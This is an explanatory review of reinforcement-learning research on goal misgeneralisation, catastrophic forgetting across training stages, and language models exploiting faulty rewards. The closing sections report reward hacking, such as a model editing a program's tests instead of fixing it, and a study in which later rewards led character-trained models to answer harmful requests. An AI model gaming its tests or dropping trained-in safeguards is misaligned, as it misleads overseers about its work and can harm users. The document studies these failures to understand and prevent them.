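*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin earns reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used PPO to train agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated game levels. The agents got a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agents with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

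This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skill in a new situation but pursues something other than what earned reward in training. Unlike reward hacking, it can occur even when the reward is computed correctly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin experiment as its example.

The agent wasn't learning during the test, so the experiment can't show how long this behaviour would last if training continued with the coin in its new places.

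Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten random seeds. Their agents scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, which suggests that they collected coins only when these happened to be in their way. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

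### Two goals with the same reward

The 100,000 training levels differed in layout, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" therefore earned the same reward in every level, so the reward could not determine which goal the agent learned. That depended on which was easier for the network to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to be more likely to learn goals that rely on simpler features or give more frequent feedback.

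If even a few training levels place the coin elsewhere, an agent that ignores the coin earns less reward than one that seeks it. Suppose the agent that ignores the coin still runs into it in 55% of the levels where the coin's position is random. If 2% of training levels have a random coin position and the coin is worth 10, this agent loses an average of 10 × 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.09 per level, which is less than 1% of the available reward.

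In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, this small share of random levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end, and larger shares reduced it further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of each training level, and their agents then found coins anywhere in a level.

### Further training that leaves the old goal alone

Resuming training helps only if the new training includes evidence against the old behaviour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained 96 of them to find a second object. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. The training was staged, although the first goal was not preparation for the second.

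Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. Agents continued to favour the colour and shape of their first object, even when the second object had neither. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still preferred blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape, and training on an object raises that sum until it reaches 1/τ, where reward and entropy bonus balance, as in the two-action example. The table shows a simplified version in which every feature starts at zero, all features learn equally fast, and 1/τ is 1.4, close to the value that fits their data.

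| Training | Blue | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0 | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

The agent in the second row meets no blue objects or diamonds while it learns about red crosses, so nothing lowers their value. In the last row, the agent already values red when the second stage begins. Red and the cross share the remaining 0.7, so the cross gets half the value it would otherwise have had. Brown and Young saw both effects in their agents.

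Brown and Young's full model correctly predicted the preferred object in 88% of the clear-cut choices. A version that considered only the last training stage was right in 77%, and one that included both stages but ignored their order was right in 87%. The goals an agent had trained on therefore mattered much more than their order. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, and used the same network design and kind of maze for all of them.

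### Avoidance after the danger has gone

An agent can also keep an old behaviour because it never goes where it would find the evidence against it. In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (2026) changed the training of PPO agents so that each agent's behaviour resembled one of seven psychological disorders. Six of the changes added one term to the reward, and the seventh lowered the discount factor. Prasad presents the disorders as computational analogies, not as models validated against patients.

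The anxiety test used a grid world with two equally distant goals. The larger goal lay behind a corridor lined with lava, while the other, worth 15% as much, was in the open. The added term penalised the agent whenever a threat was in view. With this term at its strongest setting, agents never went for the larger goal, whereas ordinary PPO agents did so 73% of the time. In the post-traumatic stress test, a tile on the short route to the goal gave the agent a shock, but the agent could take a long, safe detour.

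Prasad continued to train the most severely affected agents, either with the change removed or, as a control, with it still in place. Each condition had five runs.

| Disorder and what caused it | Measure | Change removed | Change kept | Sign of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mania: penalty when threats are out of view | Death rate | 0.00 | 0.53 | Lower |
| Compulsive checking: bonus for returning to a checkpoint | Checking rate | 0.00 | 0.23 | Lower |
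| Addiction: repeatable bonus on a "drug" tile | Time on the tile | 0.00 | 0.68 | Lower |
| Depression: cost for moving | Forward moves | 0.20 | 0.00 | Higher |
| Anxiety: penalty when threats are in view | Choice of the larger goal | 0.20 | 0.00 | Higher |
| Post-traumatic stress: shock on the short route | Use of the short route | 0.20 | 0.00 | Higher |
| Impulsivity: steeper discounting | Choice of the larger, later reward | 0.00 | 0.11 | Higher |

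Mania, checking and addiction disappeared. The depressed agents began to move again, but far less than healthy agents, which moved forward in roughly 80% of their actions. The impulsive agents did not recover.

The figure of 0.20 for anxiety and post-traumatic stress averages runs that differed sharply. Its 95% confidence interval, ±0.39, is exactly what we would get if one agent in five recovered fully and the other four not at all. With so few runs, one recovery is no real evidence that removing the penalty or shock had any effect.

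Addiction and avoidance probably differ because only the avoidant behaviour still earns a reward. Once the bonus has gone, the drug tile gives no reward, so an agent that wanders off loses nothing and may find the goal. The anxious agent still earns 0.15 every time it takes the safe option. If falling into the lava earns nothing, an attempt at the larger goal has to succeed more than 15% of the time to be worth more than the safe option, and an agent that is out of practice may not succeed that often.

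The agent is also unlikely to try other actions often enough to discover the larger goal. Suppose reaching that goal takes five moves, each of which the agent now makes only 10% of the time. It would complete all five on average once in 100,000 episodes, but the 600,000 steps of its original training would allow at most 60,000 episodes of ten steps. Agents already unlearn a near-certain action slowly, and this one would do so even more slowly because it must take several unlikely actions in a row before it sees any benefit.

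Prasad first tried rewarding agents for reaching the feared route, but this failed because they never went there. A penalty on the safe route, which started high and faded to zero during training, worked much better. It discouraged avoidance, much as exposure therapy prevents a patient from avoiding what they fear. When tested in the original grid worlds, the anxious agents chose the larger goal 93% of the time over 15 runs, and the agents with post-traumatic stress took the short route 90% of the time over 10 runs. If the agent in each run again recovered either fully or not at all, then 14 of 15 anxious agents and 9 of 10 agents with post-traumatic stress recovered, compared with 1 of 5 of each without the penalty. Differences that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.005 and p = 0.02, Fisher's exact test).

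The evidence that the earlier anxiety itself caused the persistence is weaker. Agents of Prasad's own design, trained from scratch without the penalty for threats, chose the larger goal only 53% of the time. If each formerly anxious agent had the same chance of learning to choose it, at most one in a group of five would succeed about 15% of the time. Many agents may therefore get stuck on the safe goal in this grid world whatever their history. That would also explain why the treated agents chose the larger goal more often than agents that had never been anxious.

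Prasad also tried to produce anxiety in a three-dimensional environment, but even healthy agents always avoided the threat, so the penalty made no difference. All the evidence on recovery comes from small grid worlds.

A learner can correct itself when it can't avoid the consequences of its behaviour. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. As the agent became more skilled, it cut down almost all the trees, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some. When the researchers changed the environment so that trees couldn't grow back once all of them were gone, the agent cut them all down and never recovered, because no action could then earn reward.

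### A wrong goal or a habit

We could describe the CoinRun agent as pursuing the wrong goal, or simply as having a habit of running right. The first description is useful only if it predicts something the second doesn't.

Shah and colleagues call an agent's behaviour consistent with a goal if the agent performs the corresponding task well, whether or not anything in its network represents that goal. Even in this weak sense, a wrong goal matters in practice, because an agent that skilfully does the wrong thing can do more harm than one that breaks down. In one of their examples, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that chose the wrong order, the agent followed it and scored far worse than random movement, even though its inputs included the penalties it was receiving.

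The best case for describing an agent as having a goal comes from mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. The route to a corner often leads away from it for a while, so an agent that only preferred moving up and right would often get stuck.

Brown and Young's agents also chose consistently between objects. The researchers scored each object using three quarters of the pairs, and the scores predicted the winner in 90% of the clear-cut choices among the remaining pairs. A separate habit for each pair would not produce such an orderly ranking, though a network that moves towards whatever most resembles its training objects might.

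The habit reading is more convincing for CoinRun, where moving right is almost always correct. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared a trained agent with a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels and the program in 55.50%. In one level, with the coin behind it, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely.

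It is also hard to say which goal the agent has. When Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the end wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But its critic, which estimates future reward, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. The agent's policy and critic had therefore learned different things, and neither had learned to seek the coin.

Even a clear preference may have a simpler explanation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently because it preferred colour to shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this result and examined many more agents trained from different random seeds. It concludes that the agents detected their target through one colour channel of the image,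 and that the choice of channel was arbitrary.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test of whether a path is more probable for an agent heading to some particular square or for a device that follows fixed reactions. For paths to a square where the goal used to be, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced them. But the researchers constructed these paths instead of recording a trained network, and the device could react only to the type of square in front of it, so the test rules out only very crude habits. A CoinRun level where the route to the end first goes left would be more informative, since an agent that seeks the end should turn left and one that merely runs right should get stuck.

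The agent takes the safe route because that route still earns a reward and the agent has too little experience of anything better. Prasad describes this avoidance as a self-reinforcing habit, but it isn't a habit in the sense that psychologists use for animals, and we can explain it without assuming either a habit or a wrong goal.

### How much variety is enough

Placing the coin at random in 2% of levels worked, which suggests that a small change to training can fix the problem, but other tasks need more variety. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

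Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, used three grid worlds to test smaller shares of levels that separate the intended goal from its substitute. Agents trained on randomly chosen levels learned the intended behaviour only when about 10% of levels separated the goals in two of the worlds, and about 1% in the third.

They also prove why training can fail when only a small share of the levels separates the two goals. Suppose an agent can earn between 0 and 1 in each level, and this share is α. An agent that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. If α is 1% and training only gets within 2% of the optimum, it may produce that agent.

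Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore chose levels by regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and what the agent currently earns. A mouse that always runs to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there. When the cheese is elsewhere, its regret can be as high as 1, so the method selects more of these levels until the mouse learns to look for cheese. In theory, if an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its reward on any mixture of the levels is within ε of the best possible, however rare the informative levels were in training.

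In the cheese task, when only 1% of levels separated the goals, every version of this method worked and random selection failed. But the method relies on an estimate of regret, which usually compares the agent's current reward in a level with the highest it has earned there. If the agent has never found the better option, the estimated regret is low and gives no basis for selecting the level. The anxious agents have a similar problem.

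The consequences appeared in a task where the mouse collects keys and earns reward for opening chests. High rewards in the informative levels were hard to earn by chance, and the method that created new levels by editing old ones did worse than random selection. When the researchers supplied the exact best possible reward instead, the same method worked in all three grid worlds, even when only one level in 100,000 was informative.

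Selecting levels can't help if no informative level ever appears, although editing levels to create informative ones can help. The reward must also be correct in these unusual levels, where a designer is most likely to have made a mistake. Shah and colleagues point out that designers also have to anticipate which features will matter. Every training set holds many features constant, and nobody can vary them all.

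### An agent that asks which goal was meant

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the CoinRun agent without giving it any reward in the new levels. After ordinary training, their agent, ACE ("algorithm for concept extrapolation"), explored 50 levels with the coin in random places. It compared images from these levels with rewarded and unrewarded images from training, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end of the level and one for reaching the coin. A person looked at an example of each and chose the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on its own estimate of that reward.

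| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random program that only moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose one | 71.70% |

ACE sometimes went back for a coin that the standard agent had left behind, so it had learned more than a better way of running right. Armstrong and colleagues accurately describe ACE's advantage over the random program as more than four times the standard agent's, but ACE still failed to get the coin in 28% of levels.

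The method also depends on seeing the new kind of level before deployment. If the coin had been at the end of all 50 levels, the agent could not have told the two rewards apart. Armstrong and colleagues tested the method only on CoinRun, and it is hard for others to check because the algorithm is proprietary. Later experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested different ways of choosing training levels, so they don't show whether ACE would work elsewhere.

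## Language models trained by reinforcement in successive stages

Language models start reinforcement learning with far more skills than the agents in mazes and grid worlds, so they have more skills to lose. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its policy gives the probability of each possible next token given the text so far.

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text (pre-training). It then learns to imitate examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). In the reinforcement stage, it writes its own answers to tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result, and receives a reward for correct ones.

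The first two stages use no reward, but the third depends on them, because a network with random weights would practically never write a correct solution. Imitation makes the example answer more likely, however improbable it was before, whereas on-policy reinforcement can only change the probabilities of answers that the model already produces at least occasionally. Trainers may run several successive reinforcement stages, with different tasks or rewards in each.

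### Learning from a group of answers

Many trainers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. The model writes a group of G answers to the same task, and each answer i earns a reward Rᵢ. The update depends on the answer's advantage,

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group average)/(group standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

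Suppose the model writes eight answers, and each gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If four are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1. If only one is correct, its advantage is about 2.65 and that of each wrong answer is about −0.38. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

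Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, train models on long computer tasks where all of a model's attempts in a group often fail. A model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt fails all G attempts with probability (1 − p)^G. With groups of eight, all attempts fail in 66% of groups when p is 5% and in 92% when p is 1%.

Under the same formula, a model that is right 99% of the time gets all eight answers right in 92% of groups, so further training on a mastered task changes it very little. If the reward for a task stops, every answer earns zero and the behaviour stays as it was, as in the two-action example, unless a KL penalty or training on something else changes it. If the reward reverses, the model learns only from groups that include the newly rewarded answer. The first update starting from 99% is on average about 18 times smaller than starting from 50%. It would be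 25 times smaller without the division by the standard deviation, so the division narrows the gap only a little.

### Easy problems first

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that easy tasks help a model start learning because they give frequent rewards, but that too much practice on them harms performance on harder tasks. Finishing each level before starting the next can also make the model forget earlier levels. One of the paper's schedules therefore mixes the levels and quickly reduces the share of easy problems, which improved results on hard and unfamiliar tasks.

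*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found no consistent benefit from training on easy problems before hard ones, compared with a random order and the same training budget. It tested several families of models on synthetic deduction problems, using both imitation and reinforcement. This result may differ from the more favourable one above because the starting success rates differed. A model that already succeeds in 30% of its attempts at hard problems fails every attempt in only 6% of groups of eight, so it has little need of easier problems. Vastola and colleagues' model also showed little benefit from staging unless rewards were rare.

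Persistence is better judged by what the model can still do after training. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) compared easy-to-hard training, hard-to-easy training and a uniform mixture on logical reasoning tasks. Models trained in either order kept their skill on the problems they finished with, whether hard or easy. The order changed which skills survived but not the overall range of problems the models could solve. The paper therefore attributes the advantage of easy-to-hard training on hard problems to recent practice rather than to what the models learned from the easy ones. If that is right, testing such a model only on hard problems overstates the benefit of staging.

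Mixing may help retention because of how group-based updates work. As long as a model gets an easy problem right every time, that problem causes no updates. If its success rate slips to 70%, about 94% of groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers, and the model starts learning from the problem again. Mixed training therefore corrects a declining skill automatically, like An and colleagues' rule for robots that were forgetting how to lift a box. A curriculum that drops the easy problems loses this correction.

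### Rewards for partial progress

Trainers can also make a hard task informative by rewarding progress on it. In *TEV*, a program first builds a complete, correct version of each task, such as a company's sales database, and then corrupts the files that the model has to repair. Because the program has the correct result of every stage, it can score unfinished work. The stages have weights that add up to 1, and a stage can score no higher than the lowest-scoring stage it depends on.

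Suppose three stages follow one another, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the model completes them to 100%, 50% and 80%. The last stage counts as only 50% complete, so total progress is 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.6. An attempt then earns

R = 1 if it passes the final check + 0.25 × progress at the end.

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues describe one group of eight attempts in which none passed. Two submitted incomplete work, five ran out of space for more text, and one finished the work but never submitted it. A reward given only for passing would have been zero for all eight, whereas the progress reward distinguished between them.

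The formula resembles the potential-based rewards that Ng, Harada and Russell proved leave the optimal policy unchanged, but the model keeps its progress reward at the end of an attempt instead of having it subtracted. Subtracting it would protect the optimal policy, but it would also give a group of failed attempts from the same starting point identical totals, so the model would again learn nothing from comparing them.

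Keeping the progress reward can change which policy is best, even though a passing attempt always earns more than a failing one. A policy that passes 10% of the time and otherwise makes no progress earns 0.125 on average, while one that never passes but always reaches 90% progress earns 0.225. In groups where every attempt fails, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the progress reward's small weight of 0.25, so the better half of the attempts can receive the same advantage as if they had passed.

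The progress reward raised the average score of a model with 9 billion weights from 0.25 to 0.29 on a set of computing and mathematics tasks. Training with only the final reward left the score at 0.25. The share of tasks that the model fully solved at least once in five attempts rose from 0.06 to 0.11, but these shares imply a set of 18 tasks and a gain of only one. The researchers did not train the finished models further, so the results do not show whether the new skill would persist if training continued with the final reward alone.

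### Why reinforcement may forget less than imitation

The main experiments in *RL's Razor* trained copies of Qwen 2.5, a language model with 3 billion weights, on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. Some copies learned by imitation, others by GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and no KL penalty. The researchers measured forgetting on six unrelated tests, including ones of general knowledge, common sense and programming. Because step size and other settings affect both learning and forgetting, the researchers trained dozens of copies and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. As accuracy on the new task rose, reinforcement left the other scores nearly unchanged, while imitation lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics.

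To find the cause, they used a small image network that they could train hundreds of times. For each picture of a handwritten digit, any digit of the same parity counted as correct, so 0, 4 and 8 were equally correct for a picture of a 4. The network had also learned to recognise clothing, and the researchers measured how much of that it forgot. A curve based on KL divergence from the original network, measured on the digits alone, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Lambert's R² comes from this experiment. For the language models, the figure was 71%.

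Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well. Even when the researchers weighted each change by its Fisher information, as elastic weight consolidation does, the R² was only 0.58.

They then built an ideal dataset for the network to imitate. If divergence causes forgetting, the best examples make every answer correct while keeping divergence from the original network as low as possible. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the original network answers "4" 50% of the time, "8" 19%, "0" 1% and an odd digit 30%. The closest policy that is always correct keeps only the even digits, in the same proportions, so it answers "4" about 71% of the time, "8" 27% and "0" 1.4%. Its divergence, D(new ‖ original), is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. A dataset that labels every even digit as "0" is just as correct, but imitating it perfectly gives a divergence of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6.

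Networks that imitated the ideal dataset forgot even less than those trained by reinforcement. A network that imitated a reinforcement-trained network's answers also matched that network's trade-off between learning and forgetting. This is good evidence that forgetting depends on the network's final policy, whichever training method produced it, although both tests used only the small network.

Reinforcement tends to find a policy close to the starting one because it reweights the model's own answers. The paper proves that with a reward of 0 or 1, policy gradient reaches the always-correct policy closest to its starting point, though the proof only covers families of policies simpler than those of a neural network. An experiment on science questions also supports this explanation. A method that sampled the model's own answers and learned only from the correct ones forgot about as little as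 GRPO. A method that also learned from wrong answers, but took all its answers from another source, forgot about as much as imitation.

### A weaker correlation that partly agrees

*Retaining by Doing* also attributes the advantage to on-policy data. The researchers trained models from two families on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, an arithmetic game, then tested the models' other skills, including mathematics and safety. The table gives the gain on the new task and the average loss on the others in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement.

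| Model and new task | Imitation: gain / loss | GRPO: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

These GRPO runs included a KL penalty, but removing it made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. The penalty therefore can't be the main reason for the low forgetting.

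Pooling different tasks accounts for much of the apparent disagreement between *RL's Razor* and the 0.52 correlation of divergence with forgetting. In the results for 18 smaller models listed by the paper reporting that correlation, imitation produced divergences of about 800 to 1,250 on Countdown, but no more than 61 on the other two tasks. When calculated separately for each task from the same results, the correlation is 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 each for knowledge and Countdown. These figures are rough because there are only six models per task, but they are compatible with the 71% in *RL's Razor*.

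The disagreement is about whether divergence from the original model can rank models trained in similar ways. The researchers tried two kinds of imitation, based on either a larger model's answers or the original model's own correct answers. In four of the six comparisons between them, the model that had moved further from the original had forgotten less. Divergence separates reinforcement from imitation well, but hardly helps to choose between the two kinds of imitation. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, also found that divergence does not fully predict forgetting. They suggest that models trained by reinforcement forget less because they keep more of their circuits, the groups of internal components that together perform a task. But these models also learned the new task more slowly.

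Models trained to imitate their own correct answers forgot a lot, and their divergence was between 7 and 26 times that of GRPO. By the theory in *RL's Razor*, this training should cause little forgetting, because the answers are a sample from the closest policy that always succeeds. Two passes through a fixed set of answers probably pushed the models well beyond the policy that had produced them. When the researchers generated new answers at the start of each pass, forgetting largely disappeared, so a trainer can get most of the benefit without fresh answers at every step.

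### Forgetting on a harder sequence

Both papers trained each model on one new task and then tested skills it had before. In *RL Forgets!*, Luo and colleagues trained models on five tasks in a row. They argue that older datasets can hide forgetting, because a model may have seen similar material in pre-training, which makes the skill easier to retain. Lai and colleagues (2025), for example, tested a model on datasets released two to seven years before it. Luo and colleagues chose recent tasks that combine images with text and that the models initially did poorly on.

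The table shows the accuracy of a model with 4 billion weights immediately after training on each task and again at the end of the sequence. GSPO is a later variant of GRPO, and CPO is the remedy that Luo and colleagues propose. The fifth task, on financial charts, came last, so there was no later stage in which the model could forget it.

| Task, in order | Imitation | GRPO | GSPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
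| Medical questions | 74.2 → 52.1 | 71.0 → 60.6 | 69.3 → 58.4 | 69.3 → 68.9 |
| Navigation | 72.8 → 5.7 | 46.1 → 15.3 | 85.9 → 43.2 | 83.6 → 73.7 |
| Geometry | 46.8 → 37.4 | 61.4 → 56.2 | 61.5 → 48.8 | 66.2 → 65.7 |
| Visual puzzles | 85.5 → 71.8 | 74.5 → 66.5 | 87.8 → 83.3 | 79.8 → 78.5 |
| Average loss | 28.1 | 13.6 | 17.7 | 3.0 |

Models trained by reinforcement still forgot less than those trained by imitation, which is consistent with the central comparison in *RL's Razor*, but they forgot enough to contradict the idea that reinforcement causes almost no forgetting. General ability also fell, from an average of 59.5% on eleven outside tests for the original model to 53.1% after GRPO, 50.9% after GSPO and 44.9% after imitation.

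Luo and colleagues explain the failure by where trainers measure divergence. Like kickstarting in games, the usual KL penalty compares the old and new policies only on the current task, but the model forgets because its behaviour changes on earlier ones. They prove that the change in average reward on an old task is at most

B·√(H·D/2),

where B is the largest possible difference in reward, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average divergence per token on the old task. With B = 1 and H = 200, a divergence of 0.0001 per token guarantees a loss of at most 10 percentage points. At 0.01, the bound reaches 100 points and guarantees nothing. So the bound identifies the right quantity to control, but for long answers it is useful only when the policy has barely moved.

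They conclude that the usual penalty fails to reduce forgetting, which is stronger than their results support. Adding it to GRPO reduced forgetting in both models, cutting the average loss from 13.6 points to 8.2 in the one with 4 billion weights and from 14.5 to 8.1 in the one with 2 billion. Final average accuracy rose from 48.5% to 52.2% in the larger model, but fell from 44.3% to 42.3% in the smaller one because the penalty also made it learn the new tasks less well.

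CPO is closer to elastic weight consolidation. After each task, it identifies the weights that changed most and penalises further changes to them. It needs no data from earlier tasks and no separate calculation of each weight's importance. The choice of weights matters, since CPO reached a final accuracy of 67.3%, compared with 56.2% when the same number of weights were protected at random and 55.9% for GSPO alone.

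### Robots that barely forget

Vision-language-action models, the kind that controlled the robot in *AtomicRL*, give the opposite result. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained such models on one simulated task after another, with no special measures to preserve performance on earlier tasks. On tasks that varied the positions of objects, average success rose from about 57% to 81.2%. Forgetting, the average fall in success on a task after its own training ended, was 0.3 percentage points. It stayed below 2 points across other robots' models, camera positions and task orders.

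Their model's training combined large-scale pre-training, on-policy reinforcement and low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a change BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a change of rank 32 has about 262,000 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million.

| Training | Final success | Forgetting, in points | Change in success on untrained tasks, in points |
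|---|---|---|---|
| All three components | 81.2% | 0.3 | +5.6 |
| Imitation instead of reinforcement | 29.9% | 78.7 | −50.4 |
| All weights adjustable, no LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 | −51.5 |
| Small network with 12 million weights | 13.1% | 11.4 | −56.2 |

On-policy training alone was therefore not enough. The small network's forgetting score of 11.4 understates its losses, because its success on the training tasks had fallen 53.7 points from where it began. The score counts only losses that occur after the network trains on a task, so it leaves out skills the network lost before it was trained on them.

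LoRA's low rank may not be what limits forgetting. With a rank of 512, its changes to the network had about the same average rank as those made by ordinary training, yet forgetting was only 0.6 points. Ordinary training made changes about ten times larger in total and spread them much less evenly across the network's layers. The size or the unevenness of these changes could explain why ordinary training causes more forgetting, but this comparison cannot separate the two.

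Little forgetting does not guarantee good final performance. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) points out that performance after sequential training also depends on how thoroughly the model learns each new task and how much the tasks help one another. In Hu, Shim and colleagues' experiment, the robot trained with elastic weight consolidation forgot only 0.7 points but finished at 66.1%, because the method's penalty also held back new learning.

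### Different tasks and different kinds of retention

Some of these disagreements disappear once we distinguish between retaining general ability, which comes mostly from pre-training, and retaining behaviour that an earlier reward taught. Such behaviour is closer to what a trainer shapes in stages.

| Experiment | New training | General ability after reinforcement | Behaviour that an earlier reward taught |
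|---|---|---|---|
| *RL's Razor* | One task | Nearly unchanged | Not measured |
| *Retaining by Doing*, larger models | One task | Average loss of 3.4 points or less with GRPO | Not measured |
| Luo and colleagues | Five varied tasks | Loss of 6 to 9 points | Average loss of 14 to 18 points |
| Hu, Shim and colleagues, main robot tests | Series of similar robot tasks | Gain of 3 to 6 points on untrained tasks | Loss of 1 point or less |

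The first two experiments had no second reinforcement stage, so they cannot show whether a rewarded behaviour survives one. The last two do test this, and their results conflict sharply.

The distance between tasks is a plausible explanation. All the robot tasks within a set used the same robot, kinds of image and movements, and the model succeeded in more than half of its attempts before training. Luo and colleagues' tasks ranged from medical questions to lists of directions, and the model scored between 21% and 49% before training. A simulation in *Retaining by Doing* supports this explanation. It represented a policy as two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one that had to move to a new target. Reinforcement left the old curve largely intact when the target was three units away, but began to damage it as the distance grew from four units to six.

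But no experiment with real models varied only the similarity between tasks. The two sequences also used different models and different kinds of update, and the robot lost 40.9 points when Hu, Shim and colleagues removed LoRA. The kind of update could therefore explain much of the gap between the two results. A fair test would require training one model with one method on sequences that differ only in how similar their tasks are.

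The differences between Luo and colleagues' tasks do not settle the question either. With GSPO, the model lost by far the most points on navigation, but it had also gained the most there. It lost 53% of its gain on medical questions, 66% on navigation and 56% on geometry. It lost only 7% on puzzles, but only one training stage came after them. With GRPO, navigation does stand out, since the model lost its whole gain and ended below its starting score of 21%. Navigation was also the only task that required a list of directions as its answer, which may have made the skill easier to disrupt.

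A KL penalty can either weaken or preserve behaviour taught in an earlier stage, depending on the reference model. Suppose a model originally checks its working in 5% of its answers, and a first reinforcement stage raises this to 95%. If the second stage no longer rewards checking and penalises divergence from the original model, the penalty pulls the rate back towards 5%. If the reference is instead the model from the end of the first stage, the penalty helps keep the rate at 95%, even when the trainer now prefers shorter answers.

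## Language models that learned to exploit a faulty reward

In the experiments on successive training stages, language models lost earlier skills as a side effect of learning new ones. A faulty reward can do more direct damage, because it may reinforce behaviour that an earlier stage discouraged. The usual example is reward hacking, in which a model gets reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task. For instance, a model asked to repair a program may edit the program's tests instead.

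Does good conduct taught in one stage survive a later reward for misconduct? And does hacking learned on one task carry over to others?

### Teaching a character, then rewarding the opposite

AI companies often train models to follow a written description of good conduct, called a constitution. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested what happens to this character training when later reinforcement works against it. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion weights. Their constitutions shared five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses. The original model had neither of the last two preferences, so they clearly show whether the training worked.

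The constitutions differed in the reason they gave for following the rules. In the assigned version, the model had to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them. In the value-grounded version, the other four rules followed from the one about favouring America. A third version gave no reasons. Each model first trained on documents describing its rules, then learned to imitate answers that gpt-oss-20b had written when given the constitution. Finally, it received reward when another language model judged its answers helpful and consistent with the rules.

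The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, and penalised harmful answers to the original wording. Before this stage, the original model gave harmful answers to 8% of the rewritten requests in a separate test, and no character-trained model did so for more than 1.4%. After 60 training steps, the rates were 82% for the original model and 60% for the character-trained ones. After 120 steps, they were about the same. When the researchers kept rewarding answers that followed the constitution on some of the other requests, the character-trained models still reached 65%.

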